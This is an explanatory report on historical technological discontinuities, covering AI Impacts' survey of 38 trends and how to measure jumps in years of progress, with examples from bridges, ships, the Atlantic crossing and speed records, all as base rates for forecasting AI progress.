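# Smooth or Sudden: How Technologies Have Improved Under Sustained Investment

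## Smooth trends, jumps and changes of pace

Technological forecasters estimate how well a technology will perform, or how much it will cost, at a later date. Most begin with the technology's past. Aircraft speeds, bridge spans and the capacity of memory chips all have long records, and many of these follow a fairly regular curve that a forecaster can extend. For example, Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) credits his observation with fuelling the boom in personal computing.

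Occasionally an advance is so far above a technology's past trend that anyone extending the trend would have expected it generations later. When a technology has improved steadily for years under sustained investment, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely the next advance is to depart far from the trend. The history of other technologies is one source for that estimate.

### Who has asked, and why

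Investors have long followed these curves. In the early 2000s the stock analyst Mary Meeker moved markets with slides showing the growth of e-commerce and mobile phones, according to The Star. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) applies improvement curves to business strategy, and cites work by Magee and colleagues in which yearly improvement rates ranged from 3.1% to 65% across fields. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond used data on 53 technologies to estimate how wrong forecasts based on such curves tend to be.

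AI Impacts, a small research group, looked for exceptions to smooth progress. Its founders were researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. They wanted to know whether AI might reach human-level ability suddenly rather than gradually. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the group reasoned that the frequency of leaps in other technologies could serve as a baseline, to be adjusted up or down using evidence about AI itself.

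In August 2015, *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) offered the public money for examples of large jumps. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported the reward as $50 to $500 per example. At that point the group had two large jumps on its list, nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors that physicists began to find in 1986. Suggestions also came in through Facebook and Quora, and the total eventually reached about ninety.

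The group had practical reasons for studying jumps. It argued that if advanced AI arrives in a jump, it is more likely to come sooner than people predict, take them by surprise and shift power abruptly. It would also make less sense to study when present trends will reach human level, and more sense to study how to prepare or get a warning. A later research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), lists modelling sudden progress as a particular challenge and refers to the AI Impacts work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the rarity of large jumps in past technologies as the first step in its argument that AI will improve without them.

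### Metrics and record trends

A metric is the attribute whose improvement someone is tracking, such as miles per hour for aircraft or bits per square inch for a disk. The same machine can be a jump on one metric and unremarkable on another, so any claim that a technology jumped has to specify the metric. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight things one could measure about the cotton gin, which pulls the seeds out of cotton. They include cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of workers injured. A new gin might triple each worker's output but cost so much that the price of cotton hardly changes.

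A record trend is the series of best values reached so far on a metric. It stays flat between records and never falls, so a slow aeroplane built in 1950 does not change the airspeed trend.

Forecasters mostly assume that these trends are either linear, adding the same amount every year, or exponential, multiplying by the same factor every year. A metric that starts at 100 and gains 10 units a year reaches 200 after ten years and 300 after twenty. If it grows by 10% a year instead, it reaches 259 and then 673. After two years, though, the values are 120 and 121, which are too close to tell apart if the data has any noise, and this is a constant problem with short records.

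### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance that lies far above what the past trend predicted. Metres of bridge and degrees of temperature do not compare, so AI Impacts converts every advance into time, by working out how long the old trend would have needed to get as far. For a linear trend:

*years of progress = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed*

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a jump equal to the whole century's expected progress scores zero, since the jump only brings the metric back to its trend.

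For an exponential trend the idea is the same, but the arithmetic uses ratios:

*years of progress = log(new record ÷ old record) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth rate) − years elapsed*

The George Washington Bridge, which joins New York City to New Jersey, is a good example of how to measure a discontinuity. The metric is the longest span, meaning the distance between two neighbouring supports. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the record as 176 metres in 1826 and 564 metres in 1929. The record therefore grew by 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 1,067 metres, about 503 metres beyond the old record. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 133 years. Subtracting the two years that passed gives a discontinuity of about 131 years; AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*,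 working in feet, gives 132.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more than 100. The bridge is large by this measure if we assume linear progress. If we instead treat the same two early records as exponential growth, at about 1.1% a year, the bridge is only 54 years ahead, which is moderate. The estimate also depends on the starting date. The Forth Bridge in Scotland had already reached 521 metres in 1890, and a forecaster who looked only at the slow decades after it would have put the 1931 bridge roughly 450 years ahead. The bridge was far ahead of its time by all three estimates, but the figure of "more than a century" depends partly on the forecaster's choice of trend.

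AI Impacts acknowledges that the history of bridge spans does not closely fit either standard shape, and that the sizes of its jumps depend on which trend line the researchers use. They therefore also label a discontinuity "robust" if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They judge this by eye, and the label is harder to justify when the trend is noisy or sparse, because a new point that misses an uncertain line is not surprising. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that only the George Washington Bridge was clearly out of keeping with the other bridge records.

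The size of a jump in metres can also mislead. In 1998 the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan raised the record from 1,410 to 1,991 metres, a bigger step than the one in 1931, but AI Impacts scores it at just 56 years. One reason is that 17 years had passed since the previous record. The other is that the average gain since 1826 had risen to about 8 metres a year, partly because of the George Washington Bridge, and a higher average gives later jumps a lower score.

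### Jumps and changes of pace

A change of pace is a lasting shift in the rate of improvement. It may or may not begin with a discontinuity, and people often conflate the two when they say that a technology "took off". In an invented example, a metric starts at 100 and gains 2 units a year, reaching 120 after ten years, and then something changes in year 11.

| What happens in year 11 | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
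|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the old trend continues | 120 | 122 | 130 | 140 | 160 |
| A jump, then the old rate | 120 | 162 | 170 | 180 | 200 |
| A faster pace (8 a year), no jump | 120 | 128 | 160 | 200 | 280 |
| A jump and a faster pace | 120 | 162 | 194 | 234 | 314 |

The jump of 42 units equals 21 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the one year that passed leaves a moderate discontinuity of 20 years. The faster pace without a jump barely registers as a discontinuity. Its first year brings 8 units instead of 2, which is three years ahead of schedule, and no later year produces a larger discontinuity. By year 17 the metric with the faster pace has overtaken the one that jumped and returned to its old rate, and by year 30 it is 80 units ahead. Someone looking only for discontinuities would have missed the change of pace, which was the more important event.

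After a jump alone, the forecaster should move the whole line up by 40 units and keep its slope. Someone who assumed that growth would continue at 42 units a year would predict 540 for year 20, when the true figure is 180. After a change of pace, the forecaster should revise the slope. Someone who kept the old slope from year 11 onwards would predict 146 for year 20, when the true figure is 200.

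In year 11, a one-off jump looks the same as a jump that begins a period of faster progress (162 in both rows). AI Impacts uses a rule of thumb: it does not change its estimate of the pace after one discontinuity, but generally starts a new trend after two in a row. There may be a case for reacting sooner. Grace noticed that sharp changes of pace in her group's survey very often coincided with a discontinuity. That would make any jump a hint of more fast progress to come, though she called this a quick observation that needs checking.

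Real changes of pace can also be hard to date. The record bridge span grew by about 8 centimetres a year on average before 1826 and by nearly 11 metres a year afterwards, more than a hundred times as fast, but AI Impacts found no clear turning point.

### Steady money and sudden money

Sustained investment means money and skilled effort directed at a metric and maintained or increased over many years. A forecaster who confuses it with a sudden surge of money will make the wrong comparison. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace presumes that this was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. The project produced an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram. But both the physics and the budget were new, so the case provides little evidence of how a technology improves under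 steady funding.

A surge in spending can produce a discontinuity even when the improvement per dollar stays the same. Imagine a field that gains one unit of improvement for every $1 billion and spends $2 billion a year, so it improves by 2 units a year. One year a government puts in $50 billion and the field gains 50 units, which is 25 years' worth of progress at the old rate, or a discontinuity of 24 years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on the same distinction between progress per unit of input and progress per year. It assumes that AI will improve without big jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about progress per calendar year.

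It is unclear whether the George Washington Bridge's record span reflects better technology or unusual demand. AI Impacts points out that span length is a decent measure of technology, because extra money buys more spans more easily than it buys longer ones. The design also seems to have been economical. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* credits the chief engineer, O.H. Ammann, with a more flexible structure that saved nearly $10 million. But builders attempt a record span only where a crossing is worth the expense. Grace was unsure why the bridge was so long, but noted that it was the world's busiest for motor traffic as of 2016, so the Hudson may have been unusually valuable to cross. Demand for record spans is less regular than demand for chips, whose buyers want a better product every year.

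### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster cannot learn from one bridge how often such things happen. That takes a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case is compared, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The base rate depends on the unit used to count it. Suppose a researcher follows ten technologies for a hundred years each. Each technology makes twenty record-setting advances, and three of the technologies see a single large jump. The rate is then 30% per technology, 0.3% per technology per year and 1.5% per advance. All three figures describe the same three jumps, so a writer can make jumps sound common or rare by choosing the unit. The figure per advance suits a forecaster asking about the next advance, while a planner with a ten-year horizon would start from the figure per year.

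Which trends are in the class matters at least as much. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Its collection also mixes metrics that people were working hard to improve with others that almost nobody was working on. A forecaster studying a well-funded technology would want the rate of jumps among well-funded technologies alone, which is harder to find. Grace ended her 2020 account with a list of open questions, and the first was whether jumps become rarer when more effort goes directly into improving a metric.

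## A count of jumps in 38 technology trends

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities and measured their size in years of progress. The survey covered 38 trends, including the height of the tallest structure on Earth and the number of Americans who died of syphilis. About a third of the trends contained at least one discontinuity that was both large and robust. Forecasters cannot directly use that fraction as a base rate for a new technology, because it depends on how the researchers picked their trends and how many centuries each trend covers.

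### How the researchers scored each advance

Members of the public sent in suggestions, some for the cash reward that AI Impacts offered until November 2016. The researchers found more by searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. For each suggestion, they then looked for data on related metrics. They found no usable data for many suggestions, and at the end of 2019 about fifty were still unexamined or only partly examined. The researchers also left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

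When the sources were vague, the researchers entered the best value they were confident of. If a record was somewhere between 10 and 12 units, they entered 10, and if an advance came sometime between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. This caution can raise or lower the scores, because an understated record makes its own jump look smaller and the next one larger.

The researchers scored a record only if there were at least two earlier records to give a trend for comparison. They skipped points whose values were too ambiguous, or where they suspected that earlier records were missing. For every other point, they looked at the trend as it stood just before, chose a starting date and a shape, and calculated the average rate of progress between the starting date and the latest record. They treated the trend as linear if it did not curve upwards, leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases,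 and looked for other curves only if the data very clearly required one. A different starting date or shape could change a score considerably, as with the George Washington Bridge.

In the last step, Grace judged by eye which discontinuities were robust. Calculation alone gave 29 events that were more than a century ahead of the earlier trend on some metric, and she judged only ten of them robust. For example, argon flashes, an extremely intense artificial light source, came out about 1,000 years ahead in 1943, but she left them out because the earlier trend in light intensity was too unclear. She expected more work to change many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

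### The ten events

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of some kind, and the other 18 had none. A single event can break several records at once, so the 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. The ten events behind the large, robust discontinuities were these:

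| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of structures | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
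| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (weapons) |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
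| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists five more events as robust but moderate: the iron-hulled warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009).

The 38 trends overlap considerably. The researchers followed four versions of the height record, and the Pyramid of Djoser was a large, robust discontinuity in three of them. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, once for cargo capacity and once for weight, and the 1919 flight also counts twice. The other seven events count once each, which makes 14 discontinuities in 12 trends. Those 12 trends are 32% of the 38, but they cover only nine subjects. Two of the nine, passenger speed and weapon speed across the Atlantic, were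 nearly the same record until 1957.

Fame was a poor guide to which technologies had jumped. Penicillin did not produce a discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using the drug widely. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, fired no faster than some other guns of the time. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications cables both rose fairly smoothly. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in cotton cleaned per worker. Some of these negative results are weak, because for several metrics the group had enough data to check only one suspected jump.

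### From the count to a forecast

AI Impacts expressed the frequency of large, robust discontinuities in several ways. The right-hand column covers only those trends that had at least one.

| Unit | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Per trend, over its whole recorded history | 32% | 100% |
| Per trend per year | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Per new data point | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

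If a trend has a 0.1% chance of a large, robust discontinuity each year, its chance of going 20 years without one is 0.999^20, or about 98%. That leaves roughly a 2% chance of at least one.

The 32% is the chance that a trend drawn from this sample had a jump at some point in its recorded history, which spans more than two centuries for warships and many thousands of years for tall structures. At 0.1% a year, a trend would take about 385 years to reach a 32% chance of a jump. The chance of a large jump within two decades would be about 2% at that rate, so an estimate of 32% would be about sixteen times too high.

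On average, 14% of the total progress in a trend came in large, robust discontinuities. This figure is useful to a forecaster who wants to know how a technology will reach a particular level of performance. If the sample is a fair guide, a level picked at random has about a one in seven chance of falling inside a jump, whenever the technology reaches it. Jumps made up only 1.4% of the data points but contributed about ten times that share of the progress because they were so big.

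The yearly figure is less reliable than it looks because it gives a short trend as much weight as a long one. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then took the mean of those rates. If one trend had a single jump in 100 years and another had a single jump in 10,000, their rates would be 1% and 0.01% a year, and the mean would be about 0.5%. Pooling the years would instead give two jumps in 10,100 years, or about 0.02% a year. In the real data, pooling all the years of all the metrics also gives about 0.02% a year, a fifth of the published average, and reduces the 20-year forecast from 2% to 0.4%. But as AI Impacts points out, thousands of early years with poor data dominate the pooled figure.

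A forecaster today might care more about the recent past. Nine of the ten events happened after 1850, and they produced 11 of the 14 discontinuities. If all 38 trends had run from 1800 to 2019, they would cover about 8,300 years in total, for a rate of 0.13% a year. Many of the trends started much later than 1800, so the rate must be higher. Even at double that rate, the chance of a discontinuity in a given trend over 20 years is only about 5%. A lower estimate may also be reasonable, because only one of the ten events, the superconductor, came after 1960.

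Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps had proved more common than she previously thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier been impressed by how hard it was to find good examples and how often promising suggestions turned out to be gradual. Later the suggestions improved, and the group found discontinuities where it was not especially looking for them. She also attributed her change of view to scoring every point systematically, which turned up many departures from trend that nobody would notice on a graph.

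### How the sample and the data affect the rates

The group favored trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, which inflated its rates. A member of the AI Impacts team described the stages of this selection in a comment on a later study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*. Someone first had to suggest a technology to the group as possibly discontinuous, and it then had to pass a quick check before anyone collected data. The 32% is the fraction of technologies passing both stages that turned out to have a large, robust discontinuity, so it leaves out every technology that nobody suggested.

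However, the group studied some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed earlier or later jumps. The share of trends with a jump still seems to be an upper bound, because the selection so heavily favoured finding jumps. The yearly rate is less clearly an upper bound, because it also depends on how far back each series begins.

Sparse old data can show jumps that never happened. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, far more than Whitney's famous machine, but the researchers suspect that their data is missing the machines in between. Their estimates of book production are noisy and have one point every fifty or hundred years, so Grace was not surprised that some points land a century ahead of the best guess.

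The exact definition of a metric can matter just as much. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the past trend if the metric is the tallest structure ever built, because the record had barely moved in the four thousand years since the Great Pyramid. If the metric is the tallest freestanding structure still standing, the tower is only 54 years ahead. Several tall church spires had been damaged and never replaced, which let shorter cathedrals take the record and made the recent trend faster. Grace judged only the 54-year figure to be robust.

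Counting in calendar years also makes large discontinuities almost impossible in fast-moving fields. If a metric grows by 1% a year, a century of progress multiplies it by 2.7, which a single remarkable machine might achieve. If it doubles every two years, a century of progress multiplies it by about a quadrillion, and even ten years, the minimum for a moderate discontinuity, multiplies it by 32. A fast-moving field with no large discontinuities may therefore still have had advances that seemed abrupt to the people working in it.

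### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* was an iron ship that the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. When it was launched in 1858, it measured 22,990 tons by an old measure of cargo capacity, about six times the Royal Navy's record of 3,759 tons for its largest class of warship.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the warships because the researchers had no long record for ships in general. Warships are a reasonable substitute, since three years earlier the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship, so the overall record cannot have been rising much faster than the warship record.

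If ship sizes grow exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. The first figure implies past growth of only about 0.4% a year, a rate at which a sixfold increase takes more than four centuries. But growth had sped up by then, with the warship record rising from 2,530 tons in 1804 to 3,759 in 1852, or about 0.8% a year. Extrapolating from only those years would put the *Great Eastern* about 213 years ahead, roughly half the published figure.

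The navy's data actually fit a hyperbola better. A hyperbolic trend speeds up so sharply that it reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in a fairly straight line and would hit zero in about 1869:

*tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)*

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. As the year approaches 1869, the sum in the inner brackets shrinks towards zero and the predicted tonnage grows without limit. A curve of this kind through the 1852 record predicts about 4,500 tons in 1859 and 9,700 in 1868. It passes the size of the *Great Eastern* less than a month before the predicted size becomes infinite. Measured against the hyperbola, the ship was only 11 years ahead in cargo capacity and 13 in weight.

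The low score is partly an artefact, though. The curve predicted ships of unlimited size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years early. A ship ten times the size of the *Great Eastern* would have received almost the same score. The hyperbola also stopped working almost at once, since about forty years passed before anyone built a ship that was larger on most measures.

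*Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, by Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the ship independently, puts it about 40 years ahead, because the next longer passenger ship appeared in 1899. The exponential trend implied 400 years. Sempere's figure is easier to picture, but nobody could have calculated it in 1858. The ship was certainly far bigger than anything before it, but there is no single answer to how many years ahead it was, and whether the discontinuity is large or only moderate depends entirely on the curve chosen.

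The curve affects the survey's totals as well. Royal Navy ships contributed 17 of the 88 discontinuities, and all 17 disappear on the hyperbola.

Sempere found the same problem in the time needed to travel round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if travel time falls by a constant number of hours each year, but 27.5 years ahead if it falls by a constant percentage. Sempere notes that the first model would eventually predict negative travel times, which is a good reason to prefer the second.

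The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Its first American voyage brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected. Grace's explanation for why the ship was built is that Brunel thought it would be good. The ship is therefore weak evidence about technologies that improve because customers keep paying for a better version. Shipbuilders could evidently have built much bigger ships than they did, but they had little reason to, and this one was built because of a misjudgment of the market.

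### Which metrics jumped most

The group sorted its metrics by what they measured. Product features are useful characteristics of an object but not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Performance measures are closer to the purpose, like the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Technical metrics describe basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of a light.

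The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, of which 2.0 were large. The other 22 metrics averaged 0.7, of which 0.3 were large. The six performance measures of products had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large.

This is what we would expect if people mostly pay for overall performance. A builder can make a ship much longer without a breakthrough by giving up speed or profit. It is harder to make a sudden large gain on a measure that already includes most of what the customer wants. But the numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because ships and tall structures account for 44 of the 88 discontinuities, and the height trends largely repeat one another. Grace adds that product features may be easier to measure, and that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in them. Either would make features with jumps more likely to reach her list.

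All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, compared with only about half of the twenty that kept a consistent shape. Some of this difference is probably circular, since a big jump can itself make a trend look inconsistent.

Grace observed that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with discontinuities. Of the 38 trends, 15 had such a change, and in 14 of those, at least one change came with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and around the time of the 1987 jump the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year.

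Part of the overlap comes from the scoring method. Suppose the pace of progress rises eightfold and the next record arrives two years later. That record brings sixteen years of progress at the old rate, so after subtracting the two years that passed, it scores as a 14-year discontinuity, even though no single device leapt ahead of the others.

A faster pace does not always last. In the seven thousand years before the Pyramid of Djoser, the record height for a structure rose from 5 metres to 13. The pyramid reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

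### Sempere's check on fifty technologies

Grace listed what a more random sample would look like as an open question, and Sempere tried to answer it in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, reasoning that its editors were not thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself whether it had ever advanced suddenly. He did not require numerical data, because he wanted to include jumps that nobody had measured.

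Sempere judged that 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the list. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust if someone investigated them properly. That would be 4 of the 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

This is well below AI Impacts' 32%, as we would expect from a sample that nobody selected for jumps. But the two numbers are not closely comparable. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) classes aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is a judgement about the inventors that isn't based on a metric. Sempere also suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's opinions. But he thought AI Impacts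 was too strict, and was surprised that it did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press as large and robust.

To estimate a yearly rate, he averaged the time each technology took to reach its first big jump. Counting from a technology's first mention gave 1,055 years, or about a 0.1% chance of a jump each year. Because printing and aviation have very long prehistories, he then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that came later. The average fell to 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. This rate applies only to technologies that eventually jump, so he multiplied it by the 10% chance that a technology is one of them, which gives about 0.1% a year overall.

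AI Impacts arrived at the same yearly figure, but this agreement offers only limited support because Sempere's figure depends on his guess that one in three big jumps would pass the stricter test. His numbers imply a chance of about 1.8% over 20 years. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

The AI Impacts researcher who commented on the study compared Sempere's list of technologies with those AI Impacts had investigated. Eight appeared in both, and Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities. AI Impacts had found discontinuities, all large and robust, in three of the seven, which is more than the one in three that Sempere had assumed. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few for the difference to be a concern. If the true rate were 32%, a sample of eight would contain two jumps 28% of the time and three jumps 27%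 of the time, so the result could not distinguish between the two estimates.

The same researcher thought that jumps might be more common in broad categories than in narrow ones. Robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere in it is more likely than a jump in a narrow category such as condoms. If so, a high rate for whole fields would exaggerate the rate for single technologies. Sempere checked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. Medium-sized discontinuities appeared in 29% of the broad categories and 10% of the narrow ones, which gives the idea some support.

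Another reader doubted that the distinction was useful. This critic argued that a historian who digs through enough archives can make almost any development look continuous, because some small group of specialists was watching a number rise gradually. The critic thought it better to ask whether the effects were sudden for everyone else and, as an example, asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs.

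Sempere answered that he had not been searching for continuity. He counted radar as a discontinuity because it improved so fast, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. Radar also had a sudden effect on people outside the field, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it.

His reply answers the objection to his own method, but the critic's point still limits how far these base rates can be used. A record trend tracks the best device in existence. European ships could grow steadily for centuries, with no discontinuities, and still shock people who had never seen one.

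## Speed records on land, in the air and across the Atlantic

AI Impacts scored five speed records: speed on land, speed in the air, and the speed of carrying passengers, weapons and messages across the Atlantic. The land and air records had only moderate discontinuities, if any, while the three Atlantic records had some of the largest in the survey. Aeroplanes improved gradually throughout, but their progress looks smooth on one metric and very abrupt on another, mostly because the metrics count different things.

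### Jet cars and the land speed record

In September 1947 the British driver John Cobb set a land speed record of 394 mph, which stood for 16 years. The American Craig Breedlove then reached 407 mph in a jet-powered car in September 1963. Lobner's *Farewell, Craig Breedlove! Thanks for the Inspiration and the Memories* describes an intense duel, mainly between Breedlove and Art Arfons, that lasted until November 1965. By then the record was above 600 mph.

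According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car took it in 1964, and by 164 mph a year from then through 1965. Whether there was also a discontinuity is less clear, because it depends on how the past trend is drawn. No record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through the whole history, but four were ahead by 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when the history is split into several straight lines. Early jet cars set the first two of these. The other two are the last records in the series, which ends with Andy Green's 763 mph in the jet car Thrust SSC in 1997.

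The two readings differ because they use different past rates. *Land speed racing absolute records* lists a 124 mph run in 1914 as the first record in which the driver went in both directions, to cancel out the wind. Between that run and Breedlove's in 1963, the record rose by about 5.8 mph a year. At that rate, a driver would have to beat the old record by nearly 60 mph to make ten years' progress at once. At 1.8 mph a year, 18 mph is enough. Breedlove and Arfons added about 200 mph in a little over two years, but in many steps, some only days apart. A single step could easily be big enough to count as a ten-year jump at the slower rate but too small at the faster one.

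Both choices are defensible. The pace had changed several times before, so a forecaster had some reason to average over the whole history. But Grace points out that the shorter trends are very well defined, which is a reason to expect them to continue.

The better choice also depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. In late 1964 the new, steep line was the better guide to the following year, but it was far too steep for a longer forecast. Starting from 600 mph in November 1965 and adding 164 mph a year would have given about 5,800 mph for 1997. The average rate since 1914, by then about 9 mph a year, would have given roughly 900 mph, much closer to the actual record of 763 mph.

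The official record also depended on which vehicles the rules allowed. Officials at first refused to recognise Breedlove's 1963 run because his car had only three wheels and its engine did not drive them. In December 1964 the governing bodies for cars and motorcycles agreed to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels. If they had insisted on driven wheels, the official record would have excluded the jet cars, and the burst of progress would be missing from the data.

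### How a newer method overtakes an older one

The first jet car beat Cobb's record by only 13 mph, and AI Impacts does not count it as a discontinuity. The rapid progress came afterwards. We would expect this pattern from overtaking, in which a newer method improves faster than an older one and passes it, so the overall record starts to rise faster.

In an invented example, cars with driven wheels start at 400 mph and gain 2 mph a year, while jet cars start at 250 mph and gain 50 mph a year:

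| Year | Driven wheels | Jets | Overall record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 250 | 400 |
| 1 | 402 | 300 | 402 |
| 2 | 404 | 350 | 404 |
| 3 | 406 | 400 | 406 |
| 4 | 408 | 450 | 450 |
| 5 | 410 | 500 | 500 |

Neither method ever jumps, but the right-hand column shows a gain of 44 mph in year 4. That equals 22 years of progress at the old rate, or a discontinuity of 21 years after subtracting the year that passed. If the drivers had made an attempt every week, the record would have risen by about 1 mph at a time and the discontinuity would have vanished, though the change of pace would have remained. So whether one method overtaking another counts as a jump or as smooth progress can depend on how often people try for the record.

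The right-hand column shows no sign of the change before year 4. A forecaster who also followed the jets could have seen in year 1 that they were gaining 50 mph a year and would take the record within about three years. Grace suspects that the real land speed and altitude records contained similar cases, where an observer could have watched the newer method improve for some time before it took the record. She lists this as a question to investigate rather than a finding.

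### One jump in seventy years of airspeed

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds one discontinuity. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. The record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year since 1903, and at that rate a gain of 310 mph would have taken a little over 19 years. It came about half a year after the previous record, so the discontinuity was 19 years.

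From then until 1965, the record rose by 129 mph a year, about eight times the earlier rate. A faster pace can produce a discontinuity by itself, as in the example above, but it cannot explain most of this one. Half a year at the new rate adds only about 65 mph, so the Fairey Delta 2 was well ahead of even the faster trend that followed. There were about sixty earlier records to compare it with.

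The Fairey Delta 2 was a state-funded research aircraft. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, Britain was far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s, and the Ministry of Supply asked for an aircraft to investigate flight near and above the speed of sound. One reason a country trying to catch up could make the biggest jump on the chart is that AI Impacts counted only official records by crewed aircraft that could take off under their own power. This excluded rocket planes released from bombers, some of which had already flown faster. The jump was real on this metric, but it overstates how much faster people could fly in 1956 than in 1955.

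### Why the first flight across the Atlantic was so far ahead

AI Impacts looked for the fastest Atlantic crossing that had carried a person, or could have. Its *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the equivalent record for weapons. The two records are identical until 1957, because until then the fastest way to deliver a bomb across the ocean was in a crewed vehicle. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, or about 1.15 mph.

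| Year | Vehicle | Record | Knots | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | Both | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | Both | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | First non-stop flight | Both | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor, an airliner | Both | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, an airliner | Both | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7, a Soviet missile | Weapons | about 10,000 | about 500 |
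| 1973 | Concorde, a supersonic airliner | Passengers | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71, an American spy plane | Passengers | 1,569 | 21 |

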